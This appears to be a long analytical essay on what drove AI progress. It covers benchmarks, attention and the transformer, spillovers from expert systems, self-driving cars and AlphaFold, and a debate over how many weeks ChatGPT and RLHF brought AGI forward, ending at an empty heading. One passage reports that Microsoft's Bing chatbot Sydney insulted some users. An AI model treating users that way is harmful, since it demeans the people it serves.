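Koch and Peterson argue that AI is a counterexample to the usual assumption that a science progresses through basic research, with scientists choosing their own questions. Until the 1980s, AI's leading researchers had generous grants and great freedom, but they couldn't agree on what intelligence was or how to compare their theories. The field made its most dramatic progress after it let outsiders set its tasks, and largely because it did so. A single measure of accuracy let researchers make progress without settling their philosophical arguments.

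The timing fits, but computers also improved over the same period. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every two years, a dollar bought almost 6,000 times as much computing power in 2012 as in 1987. AI would probably have advanced faster after 1987 than before under almost any funding system. Koch and Peterson themselves cite weak computers as one reason for the earlier stagnation.

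DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s also had a practical goal set by an outside agency, but nobody agreed on how to measure success, and the programme ended in an argument. In the 2012 contest that AlexNet won, academics had built the dataset and chosen the task, and labelling photographs was not an application for any particular customer. Both cases suggest that agreement on a score mattered more than who chose the task. This weakens the claim that applications drove the progress, because researchers can agree on a score for a problem that nobody wants to turn into a product.

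Koch and Peterson also warn that the system that sped up AI made it narrower. They call the result a monoculture because, like a farm with a single crop, it is very productive but loses variety. In the early years of machine learning, researchers often plotted a system's accuracy against the number of examples it had learned from, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Later papers mostly replaced these curves with tables of final accuracy. Methods then got little credit for being easier to explain or needing less computing power.

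Once larger networks reliably improved the scores, companies had a safe way to make progress. A senior scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, while intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable. The National Research Council raised a similar concern in 1999, writing that DARPA's annual speech tests might have narrowed the range of approaches.

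Benchmarks alone don't make a field converge on one method, though. Several families of methods coexisted for 25 years under this system, and the field narrowed only when deep learning began to perform far better than the rest. A shared score seems to keep the competition open while methods perform similarly and to concentrate effort on one method once it leads. It could therefore speed up progress within a paradigm but delay the next one, especially if the new method needs years of work to match the old one's score.

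### From translation to the transformer

Translation researchers already had a common task when neural networks arrived. They competed every year to translate a shared set of news articles, and usually scored the results with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a machine's translation shares with a human one. The leading systems in the early 2010s were statistical and built on IBM's work.

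In 2014 Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google published a much simpler design, called sequence-to-sequence. One LSTM converts the English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and another generates a French sentence from that list. Nobody has to build any knowledge of grammar into the system. The same design can in principle turn any sequence into any other, such as a question into an answer.

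Its weakness is the fixed-length list, which has to hold a sentence of 50 words in the same space as one of five. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, who had met the same problem in a similar design, had published a way around it a few days earlier. Their network keeps a separate list of numbers for every English word and decides afresh, before writing each French word, which of them to use. It gives each English word j a relevance score, s<sub>j</sub>, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

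weight of word j = exp(s<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(s<sub>k</sub>)

The network then takes the weighted average of the words' lists. Suppose it is about to write the French for "river" and gives a score of 3 to "river", 1 to "crossing" and 0 to "the". The weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the average mostly reflects the list for "river". In this method, called attention, training adjusts the scores along with everything else, so people don't have to mark which words correspond.

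Bahdanau and colleagues still used a network that read the words in order. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed that network and kept the attention. In their transformer, the words of a sentence also attend to each other. Uszkoreit, one of the inventors, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" in his post *Transformer* (2017). A network that reads from left to right has to carry "bank" through every word until it reaches "river". A transformer can compare the two words in a single step, and the team's English-French model did this.

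The table shows published BLEU scores on the 2014 news test:

| System | English to French | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical system used for comparison, 2014 | 33.3 | – |
| Sequence-to-sequence, five models combined, 2014 | 34.8 | – |
| Bahdanau and colleagues' network without attention, 2014 | 17.8 | – |
| The same network with attention, 2014 | 26.8 | – |
| Google's large LSTM system with attention, 2016 | 39.9 | 24.6 |
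| Transformer, 2017 | 41.8 | 28.4 |

The systems differ in size and training data, so the fairest comparison is between Bahdanau and colleagues' two networks. The one with attention scored nine points higher. It still scored below the statistical system overall, but after longer training it did slightly better on sentences without rare words, 36.2 against 35.6.

The transformer scored less than two points higher in French translation than Google's system of the year before. Someone who looked only at that score could have mistaken it for a routine improvement. The difference in training compute was more striking. Google's 2016 system took about six days to train on 96 graphics chips, while the transformer took three and a half days on eight newer ones. Later experiments also found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, which could not be seen from that score.

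### What its inventors expected

The transformer's inventors knew that they had made more than a translation system. Uszkoreit reports that the team trained the English-German network, with few changes, to work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Researchers had spent decades building specialised systems for this task, and the transformer beat all but one of them. The team had also begun to apply it to images and video.

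But Uszkoreit did not mention pretraining on enormous amounts of ordinary text, the use that made the transformer the basis of a new paradigm. A translation system learns from pairs of sentences, and people have translated only a small fraction of what they have written, whereas a model can learn to predict the next word from any text. Koch and Peterson trace the appeal of this kind of training to a Google team that showed in 2013 that networks could learn useful relationships between words this way. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI trained an LSTM to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that it had learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. In 2018 OpenAI combined pretraining with the transformer in its first GPT model.

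Work on translation therefore produced the network design but not the whole paradigm. Pretraining came from predicting words, a task of little use to customers in itself, although speech researchers had long used it to improve their transcripts.

### Was translation the cause or only the setting?

Similar ideas appeared elsewhere at about the same time, which suggests that attention did not depend on translation. In 2013 Alex Graves built a network that produced realistic handwriting. It slid a soft window along the text to find which letters to write next, much as attention finds the relevant word. Less than two months after Bahdanau and colleagues' paper, Graves and colleagues at DeepMind described a network that used similar weights to look things up in a memory, which they trained on artificial exercises such as copying and sorting. By 2016 other researchers had built systems in which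 words in a text attended to each other to answer questions that tested reading or logic. Uszkoreit had worked on one of these systems.

However, translation did shape the method, because it was a more demanding task than handwriting and led to a more general version. Graves's handwriting window could only move forward, because people write letters in order. Translation often requires jumping back and forth, since French and English order words differently, and Bahdanau and colleagues gave this as their reason for letting attention move freely. Translation also had millions of example sentences and a well-known test, so other researchers could see at once that the idea worked.

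The case for translation as a cause is stronger for the transformer. Training on so many sentences was slow, and Uszkoreit presents the design's fit with parallel chips as one of its main advantages. Two rival designs he discusses, ByteNet and ConvS2S, also made training less sequential, and their inventors tested them on translation. Several teams were therefore working on the same problem, largely because of translation.

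If nobody had worked on translation, attention would probably have arrived within a year or so anyway, because Graves was already close to it. The transformer might have taken a year or two longer. These delays are guesses, but they are much shorter than the decades one might assume from the transformer's later importance. They are also estimates for removing an entire field of research, and an extra million dollars for translation in 2014 would have had a far smaller effect.

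### Which tasks produce general methods?

We can't tell from two successes, speech and translation, how often work on an application leads to a new paradigm, because people remember the applications that did and forget the rest. Some less successful cases help show what made these two unusual.

One requirement is plenty of data. Koch and Peterson describe a 2017 competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, that brought the common task framework to social science. The machine learning models of the time could not overcome the sparsity of the data. Speech and translation researchers, by contrast, could use recordings, transcripts and translated documents that people had often produced for other reasons. They could also test new ideas often, because a computer did the scoring.

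Protein folding also had data and a clear score, and biologists held a prediction contest every two years. AlphaFold effectively solved the prediction task. It used attention, which came from language research, but has not produced a method as widely useful in AI. This is most likely because a protein-folding system can exploit facts that are true only of proteins. Language offers fewer such shortcuts because people use it to talk about everything. Pierce may have been right that understanding speech requires a lot of general knowledge. He took this as a reason to give up, but it also made speech and translation good problems for finding methods that work elsewhere.

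The new method must also do reasonably well early on, or people will abandon it before it succeeds. Statistical speech recognition was competitive in its first public test, and so was the transformer. An application is a poor place to develop a paradigm that will be worse than existing products for ten years, because customers and sponsors will want the better product in the meantime.

Finally, other people have to learn how the method works. DARPA required disclosure, while Google chose to publish the transformer's design and release software that let anyone train one by typing a few commands. If Google had kept the design secret, it would have had a better translation service, and OpenAI would have had to find another basis for GPT. Companies now disclose much less. Koch and Peterson note that OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its models after GPT-3, as it began to sell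 them. An equally general method discovered today through work on a product could stay inside one company for years.

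## When does heavy investment in an application leave the rest of AI unchanged?

Work on speech recognition and translation contributed far more to the rest of AI than its sponsors had paid for. Other applications have absorbed a lot of money and contributed much less. Forethought suggests a way to tell in advance which kind an application will be. Some uses of AI, such as automated negotiation tools, are peripheral to core AI progress because improving them doesn't help anyone train a better model. Forethought sees only two ways such a tool could affect AI timelines. It could add to the general excitement about AI and attract investment, which would shorten them, or draw talented people away from other AI work, which would lengthen them.

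A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests how small these effects are. Suppose a negotiation start-up hires five people who would otherwise have joined the 5,000 researchers working on core AI, and its success leads investors to add $10 million to the $250 billion they already put into AI each year. If progress were proportional to both people and money, losing five researchers for a year would delay the field by about nine hours, and the extra money would speed it up by about 20 minutes. The real effects are probably smaller, because extra people and money have diminishing returns. So Forethought is very likely right that one peripheral product hardly matters to the pace of AI progress.

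An entire boom could be different because it might involve thousands of people and billions of dollars. Forethought also expects some applications to have larger effects through spillovers. For example, tools that automate research in one area may help people automate it in another. Expert systems, self-driving cars and AlphaFold are useful tests because each was prominent enough that a large effect on the rest of AI should be visible.

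### Expert systems

An expert system was a form of symbolic AI in which a program called an inference engine applied a specialist's rules. To build one, engineers interviewed experts, drafted rules, tested them on sample cases and went back to the experts when the answers were wrong. The best-known commercial example was XCON, which worked out which parts the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) needed for each computer order. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, XCON started with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

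Investment came to about $1 billion in 1985 alone, according to Senator (2026) in *Implications for AI Research*. That is roughly $3 billion in today's money. It was a lot for a small research field, although the business was small by the standards of the computer industry, and a writer who worked with AI companies at the time recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that it never grew very large. One founder remembered that a new company seemed to appear every week, and anyone with a few months of AI experience could find a well-paid job.

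The expert-systems boom mostly funded the use of existing methods. Koch and Peterson recount that by 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading AI researcher, were warning that expert systems were 15-year-old technology. The most general product was the "shell", an inference engine without rules. Researchers at Stanford made one by removing the medical knowledge from Mycin, a program that diagnosed blood infections, so that engineers could add rules for another subject.

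But shells didn't make expert systems much cheaper, because most of the cost was in collecting the knowledge. A rule about blood infections is no help in configuring a computer, so engineers had to start again for each new subject. Senator says that customers wanted systems with the knowledge already in them, and that selling empty shells wasn't a viable business. The rules also needed constant upkeep. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. If the engineers left something out, the results could be absurd. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because its engineers hadn't included the fact that men can't have one.

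Other software developers did adopt some of the technology. Oracle and other companies added rule processing to their databases, and Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes how the same basic idea returned in the 1990s as "business logic". These uses improved ordinary software more than they improved AI. The main benefit to AI may have come from the labor of writing rules by hand, which gave researchers a reason to study how machines could learn them.

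The collapse at the end of the 1980s did more to the rest of the field than the boom had. Start-ups closed and grants became harder to get, so there were fewer opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. Forethought's analysis leaves out this effect. Excitement about an application can bring money into AI, but if the application disappoints, investors and governments may also withdraw money from researchers who had nothing to do with it.

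Expert systems were only one cause of the collapse. The Reagan administration was cutting budgets, cheap general-purpose computers were replacing the specialised machines that AI companies sold, and other DARPA projects had also disappointed. AI funding and publications kept rising in South Korea, so the collapse was not worldwide. It may have helped in the long run, because the loss of faith in hand-written rules made room for probabilistic methods and neural networks. The overall effect was most likely a delay of some years in AI research generally, partly offset by an earlier move to better paradigms, but the evidence is too thin to quantify either.

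### Self-driving cars

DARPA abandoned its disappointing self-driving military vehicle project at the end of 1987. Private companies later spent far more on the same problem, though the amount is hard to establish. Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* counted nearly $80 billion in announced deals between August 2014 and June 2017. But according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years* (2017), $47 billion of this was the chipmaker Qualcomm's takeover of NXP and $15.3 billion was Intel's purchase of Mobileye, which together make up about four fifths of the total. Buying a company doesn't in itself pay for new research, and Qualcomm gave up on the NXP deal in 2018.

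Another popular figure is $100 billion, which Jalopnik's *$100 Billion And 10 Years Of Development Later* takes from an earlier report by the consultancy McKinsey. A better figure, from McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment*, is $231 billion in disclosed investment in autonomous driving from 2010 to about mid-2025, or around $15 billion a year on average. This total excludes undisclosed spending and doesn't separate AI research from sensors, vehicles or takeovers. For comparison, Senator cites an estimate that companies invested more than $252 billion in AI of all kinds in 2024 alone.

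Brookings expected driving to be the "leading edge" of AI, with investment in language processing and image recognition to follow. Language did later attract a great deal of money, but the techniques behind that boom came mainly from work on language rather than on driving.

The clearest example of a driving technique that spread is much older than the private boom. DARPA's programme had also paid for Navlab, a series of experimental vehicles at Carnegie Mellon. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student there, trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer one of them by copying a human driver. Good driving provides no examples of how to recover when the vehicle drifts towards the edge of the road, so Pomerleau created them by shifting the camera images sideways. Engineers now often train robots by imitation, and developers use a similar method to teach language models to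 answer questions, training them on answers that people wrote. Driving was only one source of this idea, but an early and influential one, and the work cost a tiny fraction of what companies spent later.

Anything comparable from the $231 billion is harder to find. *Physical AI, part 3*, a Bank of America report (Cook and Huskey, 2026), describes "reusable intelligence" shared by cars, trucks, drones and industrial equipment. This is a bank's view of a market, and even if it is right, the benefit would go mainly to other machines that move. Driving companies may have found methods that would help elsewhere and kept them private. General methods have moved the other way, into driving. In 2024, for instance, researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose Gemini model.

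Work on self-driving cars is likely to have few spillovers to the rest of AI, because much of it goes into detailed maps, sensors and rare situations on the road. Brookings mentions a cyclist who confused a Google car in Austin by rocking back and forth at a red light, and Volvo engineers who struggled to predict how kangaroos would bound. A car has to handle such cases because mistakes can kill people, but few other AI systems need to handle them.

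Much of the recent money also pays for expansion. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 (Free Malaysia Today, *Waymo raises US$16bil to fuel global robotaxi expansion*, 2026). It borrowed another $5 billion in October, soon after launching in its 15th American city (Browning, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*, 2026). Running taxis in a 16th city requires more cars and depots, but not necessarily new AI methods.

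Disappointment with self-driving cars hasn't hurt the rest of AI the way the failure of expert systems did. Plunkett Research's *Self-Driving, Autonomous Cars Receive Massive Investments in Research and Development Worldwide* notes that General Motors dropped its Cruise robotaxi project in December 2024 after spending billions of dollars. By then, the popularity of chatbots had given investors a separate reason to fund AI. An application's failure is probably most dangerous to a field when most of the field's funding depends on that application.

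### AlphaFold

AlphaFold was a much cheaper project. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, say that training it took a few weeks on 16 of Google's AI chips and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, not counting salaries and failed experiments. The blogger couteiral, in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, calls AlphaFold 2 a side project at Google DeepMind and contrasts it with Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that grew out of it, which has raised $600 million and then another $2 billion. couteiral thinks the extra money has produced only marginal improvements in prediction, which would mean that heavy investment did little even for the application itself.

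Many of AlphaFold's methods came from elsewhere in AI. Researchers had earlier improved protein prediction by making a grid of which parts of a protein lie close together and analysing it as an image. Communications of the ACM describes one such program from 2016, which used a network based on ResNet, a design for recognising images. *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* explains that the Evoformer, the central part of AlphaFold 2, is a transformer.

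DeepMind added its own components, but some of them use facts about geometry that have no obvious equivalent in an essay or a computer program. If one part of a protein is close to a second, and the second is close to a third, then the first and third can't be far apart. AlphaFold 2 repeatedly updates its estimates for each pair of parts using information about such triangles. It also refines its predictions by feeding them back into the network. That idea is more general, but other researchers had already used similar methods. AlphaFold 2's technical contribution to general AI therefore looks small, although some later model may use more of its ideas than is apparent.

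AlphaFold also affected where people worked. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) cites a study which found that protein-prediction laboratories led by life scientists hired more computer scientists after the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018. Some of those people might otherwise have worked on other kinds of AI. But in August 2026, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported that some of the team had moved to other projects at Google, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, was leaving for Anthropic. Researchers can spend a few years on an application and then return to other AI work with more experience, so the slowdown that Forethought describes may be partly temporary.

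### A forecast that specialised methods would take over

Lohn and Musser thought AlphaFold might be an early sign of where the whole field was going. They concluded that researchers would increasingly tailor their methods to particular applications instead of relying on more compute, because the growth in compute could not continue at its recent rate for more than two or three years. The compute used to train the largest models had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. They calculated that, if this continued and prices stayed the same, a single training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, by May 2023, and more than the United States' annual output by June 2026. Halving the price of compute every two years would delay the second date by less than a year.

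They were right that growth would slow down, but training compute has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. On the old trend, a model of that size would have appeared around September 2022, almost three years before xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Even with the slowdown, developers had enough extra compute to keep improving general models.

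Researchers moved towards general models, too. Senator counted the papers at a major AI conference with "large language model" or "LLM" in their titles and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. This is a crude measure from a single conference, but the count would hardly have risen so fast if most researchers had turned to separate methods for separate tasks.

Lohn and Musser noticed that OpenAI was adapting GPT-3 to narrower products, such as the programming tool Codex, and correctly expected this to continue. But developers mostly built these applications on shared models, which makes spillovers more likely than they were with expert systems, because customers' payments can help improve a model that others use too. "How far did ChatGPT move AI timelines?" discusses how much money chatbots attracted this way.

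In 2023 CSET still said that the computing needs of the largest models were growing more slowly, and that a shortage of talent was probably a bigger constraint for most AI researchers. It may well have been right about talent, since most researchers don't train the largest models. But sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold that year, according to Epoch AI, so the largest developers were not running out of ways to spend money on chips.

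A later slowdown could still make the forecast look better. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. The largest models may reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

### Useful without changing the pace

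An application can matter a great deal even if it does nothing for AI in general. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Nearly Triples Valuation In 2 Years With $16B Raise* reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles. If the company's own figure is even roughly right, wider use of such cars could prevent a lot of deaths.

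AlphaFold has changed biology in a similar way. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) links 550,000 publications to AlphaFold 2 directly or indirectly, and estimates that 218,000 articles use elements of it in their methods. Hill and Stein give better evidence of cause and effect by comparing proteins whose structures were already known with proteins whose structures AlphaFold revealed for the first time. Basic research on the newly revealed proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to the others. They found no increase yet in early drug development aimed at these proteins, so the medical benefits may take longer. AlphaFold is important even though none of this directly improves a language model.

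For people who would prefer general AI to arrive later, the lack of spillovers is an advantage. Forethought advises them to compare the benefit of having an application sooner with the benefit of the extra time the world would gain by not pursuing it. If an application brings general AI forward by only a few hours, the lost time is negligible compared with the lives it saves or the research it makes possible. The comparison is harder for an application that speeds up AI by months. Even then, Forethought expects that holding back will mean giving up more over time, because AI applications will be responsible for more of what matters in the world.

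## How far did ChatGPT move AI timelines?

ChatGPT is a strong candidate for an application that sped up AI as a whole, and one of very few for which informed people have published estimates of the speedup, measured in weeks. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could type questions to a language model. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then. Microsoft and Google were soon competing openly to put similar systems into their products.

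The estimates come from an online argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. Some people worried about advanced AI thought that researchers who had developed RLHF to make AI safer had instead made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

### Training a model on people's preferences

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it gets. If someone types a question, the model may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers want it to give useful answers instead. According to *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the problem that training needs a reward and nobody can write a suitable one by hand.

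In OpenAI's version, people first wrote example conversations for the model to imitate. The model then produced several answers to the same prompt, and people ranked them. Engineers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. If answers A and B have scores r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r<sub>B</sub> − r<sub>A</sub>))

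If two answers score 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise training can produce strange text that scores well but that people would dislike.

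Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and he defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He saw RLHF as a first step towards harder methods, in which AI systems would help people judge the work of other AI systems. A mid-2017 prototype with an LSTM didn't look promising enough to scale up, but a larger team completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and others at OpenAI later applied the method to products.

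### Was it the method or the product?

Commenting on the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where it appeared, argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought the product mattered more. OpenAI had trained the model to talk to ordinary users instead of serving programmers, and had made it very easy to try. Most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since 2020 until ChatGPT came out. He expected that a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had about the same effect.

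Two models that OpenAI sold to programmers allow a rough test of RLHF's effect. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and used RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons in which RLHF made a real but modest difference. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models, such as the training data, so even this difference may not all be due to RLHF. But one commenter who had tried to hold conversations with the older model found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out.

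Another test came in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and insulted some users. A commenter on Habryka's side, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, concluded that RLHF was what turned a model into a product a company could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF did not. A third suggestion, which fits both tests fairly well, is that RLHF does little for a model's best answers but prevents many of its worst ones. A large company may decide whether to release a chatbot based on its worst answers, so RLHF may have helped make it possible to release ChatGPT.

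But OpenAI had offered programmers closely related models for months without causing nearly as much excitement. The free chat page therefore best explains why investors took notice when they did. This supports the case for applications, although the page would have impressed nobody without the paradigm behind it.

### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first found this unreasonable. He asked how much credit would be left for OpenAI's existence, the decisions of Google's leaders, the transformer and GPT-3 if ChatGPT got $10 billion. He suspected that if every cause were credited this generously, the credits would add up to far more than the total.

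Habryka replied with a guess that total AI investment in 2023, including research inside large companies, was $200 to $500 billion, and that it could easily be 50% higher or lower depending on the year. If half of that variation depended on how well products did, products would account for $50 to $125 billion of it. ChatGPT's share would have to be 8% to 20% of that amount to reach $10 billion, which he thought was about right for the biggest AI product in years.

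Christiano then conceded that this made the claim look bolder than it was. Independent influences partly cancel, because some raise investment while others lower it. Only their variances add up. A hundred independent influences of $10 billion each produce a typical swing of $100 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². If products typically move investment by $50 to $125 billion, a $10 billion effect is only 0.6% to 4% of the variance, which leaves room for many influences as large as the one Habryka proposed.

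In the same comment, Christiano accepted that a 2 to 5% increase in investment was plausible, now that he saw how broadly Habryka was defining the term. He guessed that this increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He guessed one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole, including effects other than investment.

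Christiano gave no calculation, but these numbers are easy to reproduce. For the single year, if progress were proportional to investment, an extra 2 to 5% of investment would add 2 to 5% of 52 weeks, or 1.0 to 2.6 weeks. But investment has diminishing returns, partly because skilled people are scarce. If 10% more investment produces only 3% more progress, the gain falls to between 0.3 and 0.8 weeks, which fits his estimate of less than a week.

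A lasting increase has a different effect. If investment is growing anyway, raising it permanently by 2% means that it reaches every later level a little sooner. How much sooner depends on the growth rate:

| Growth in AI investment per year | Time gained from a lasting 2% increase | Time gained from a lasting 5% increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 weeks | 13.9 weeks |
| 50% | 2.5 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
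| 100% | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks |

These figures are upper limits for the effect on AGI, because they assume that only money drives progress. Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks is reasonable if investment doubles each year, or if it grows more slowly but much of the progress depends on other things. In a slow-growing field, the same $10 billion would matter much more. The growth rate affects the answer about as much as the size of the investment, although the two sides spent far more time arguing about the size.

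### Is some money worth more than other money?

Habryka accepted the 2 to 5% figure but not the estimate of one or two weeks. He thought that much of the money ChatGPT attracted would go directly towards AGI, and so would speed up AGI perhaps three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on applications shortens timelines only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research, though he called this a random guess with huge uncertainty. After allowing for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, he estimated that it had shortened timelines by 8 to 16 weeks.

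Multiplying one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, which is less than his estimate. The rest has to come from the race and from his belief that the extra investment would lead to more investment later.

His two guesses also limit each other. Suppose a fraction x of all AI investment goes to AGI research and the rest goes to applications that do a tenth as much per dollar. The average dollar then does x + 0.1(1 − x) as much as a dollar of AGI research. If x is 10%, the average is 0.19, so a dollar that ChatGPT attracted would do at most 5.3 times as much as the average dollar, even if all of that money went to AGI research. The limit falls to 3.1 times if x is 25% and 1.8 times if x is 50%. The multiplier of three to five therefore requires that no more than about a quarter of AI investment was going to AGI research in 2023. That is plausible under a definition broad enough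 to include spending by Tesla and by governments. It would be harder to defend today, because general models now receive a much larger share of the money.

The tenfold guess is the most direct comparison in the exchange between spending on general methods and spending on applications. It strongly favours general research, though "AGI research" includes training bigger models with known methods as well as looking for new paradigms. It is close to the 11% that the break-even calculation in "What do economic models of innovation predict?" gave for a modest product, but both numbers depend on guesses, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

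The guess is also about an ordinary application, and ChatGPT wasn't one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI spent $100 million on building and running it in the first few months, that it attracted $10 billion in investment, and that half of that money went to AGI research. Each dollar spent on ChatGPT then brought in $50 for AGI research. A funder could hardly have planned for this, since even OpenAI didn't expect such a success, and thousands of other AI products have attracted almost nothing. If one product in 1,000 does this well and the rest have no effect on investment, each dollar spent on AI products brings in an average of only 5 cents for AGI research.

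A few days after the exchange, when the UBS figures came out, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%. If the increase applies to his estimate in weeks as well as the one in dollars, his range becomes 12 to 24 weeks. Christiano's range was 1 to 4 weeks, so they disagreed by roughly a factor of ten. Even so, neither thought ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by as much as six months.

### Would somebody else have done it?

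Christiano thought the whole $10 billion was the wrong measure of ChatGPT's effect, because people were underestimating language models and would have realized it sooner or later. He thought it would be better to ask how much investment ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long. If ChatGPT hadn't changed people's minds, he expected that the release of GPT-4 probably would have.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. The company had finished training it in August 2022, so ChatGPT's success can't have sped up the training. If Christiano is right, ChatGPT brought the investment boom forward by at most about 15 weeks, and AGI by less than that, because researchers would have kept having ideas and chips would have kept improving in the meantime. This makes the upper half of Habryka's revised range hard to defend, unless the race between companies changed something permanently.

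The argument assumes that GPT-4 would have affected the public as much as ChatGPT did, which isn't certain. OpenAI had sold its earlier models mainly to programmers, and if it had sold GPT-4 the same way, the public might have overlooked it too. Habryka also doubted that other companies were close behind. He said that 18 months had passed since GPT-3 without anyone else producing such a product. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He added that Anthropic, the only other leading laboratory with an RLHF system, consisted largely of former OpenAI staff.

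Before ChatGPT launched, Anthropic had built a similar assistant and chosen not to release it, and Google had capable conversational models. At least three companies could therefore have launched a popular chatbot in 2023. Without ChatGPT, one would most likely have arrived a few months later, or possibly a year later. Allowing for the other things that drive AI progress, ChatGPT's release probably brought AGI forward by two weeks to three months.

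Christiano applies similar reasoning to his own career. In a footnote he added much later, he guesses that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He also puts himself among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in that period, but not in the top ten.

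### Do small early gains compound?

Three weeks later, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London AI safety company Conjecture, criticised Christiano's post. It argues that markets are efficient only when many well-informed people compete. Very few researchers worked at the leading edge of AI before ChatGPT, and they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that looked obvious could go unused for years. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to work through a problem step by step. A small group of people around the game AI Dungeon knew about it a few years before most of the field did. Developers then began training models to do it, which made the models considerably more capable.

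This is a good reason to doubt that someone else would always do the same thing soon. But other companies' models were closer to ChatGPT than these examples suggest, and a chatbot is a much more obvious idea than chain-of-thought prompting.

Conjecture also argues that a small early gain can have large consequences because AI progress is roughly exponential until a research direction runs out. Its graph shows two rising curves, one slightly ahead of the other, with the gap between them widening over time. But the widening gap is in capability, while the lead in time stays constant. Suppose capability doubles every year and someone raises it by 2% today. In five years the gap in capability will be 32 times as large, but the field will still be only a week and a half ahead of where it would have been.

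Conjecture has a better case when growth is slow. If capability grows by only 10% a year, the same 2% gain saves almost 11 weeks, and the field may keep that lead after growth speeds up. An early push can therefore matter more than a late one of the same size. The early gain can also save more time if it raises the growth rate itself, either because ChatGPT drew in talented people who would never otherwise have entered AI or because better AI helped researchers improve AI faster. Christiano thought the number of people entering the field was probably a more important effect of ChatGPT than the weeks it saved. Another commenter observed that products that alarm the public can also increase support for regulation, which could slow progress.

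Conjecture warns that if every safety researcher dismissed a small acceleration as unimportant, the accelerations would soon add up. If each of the top 100 people accelerated AI by four days, to use Christiano's own numbers, the total would be more than a year. That total is probably too high, since several of them may have done work that one of the others would have done anyway.

### Does delay store up a later jump?

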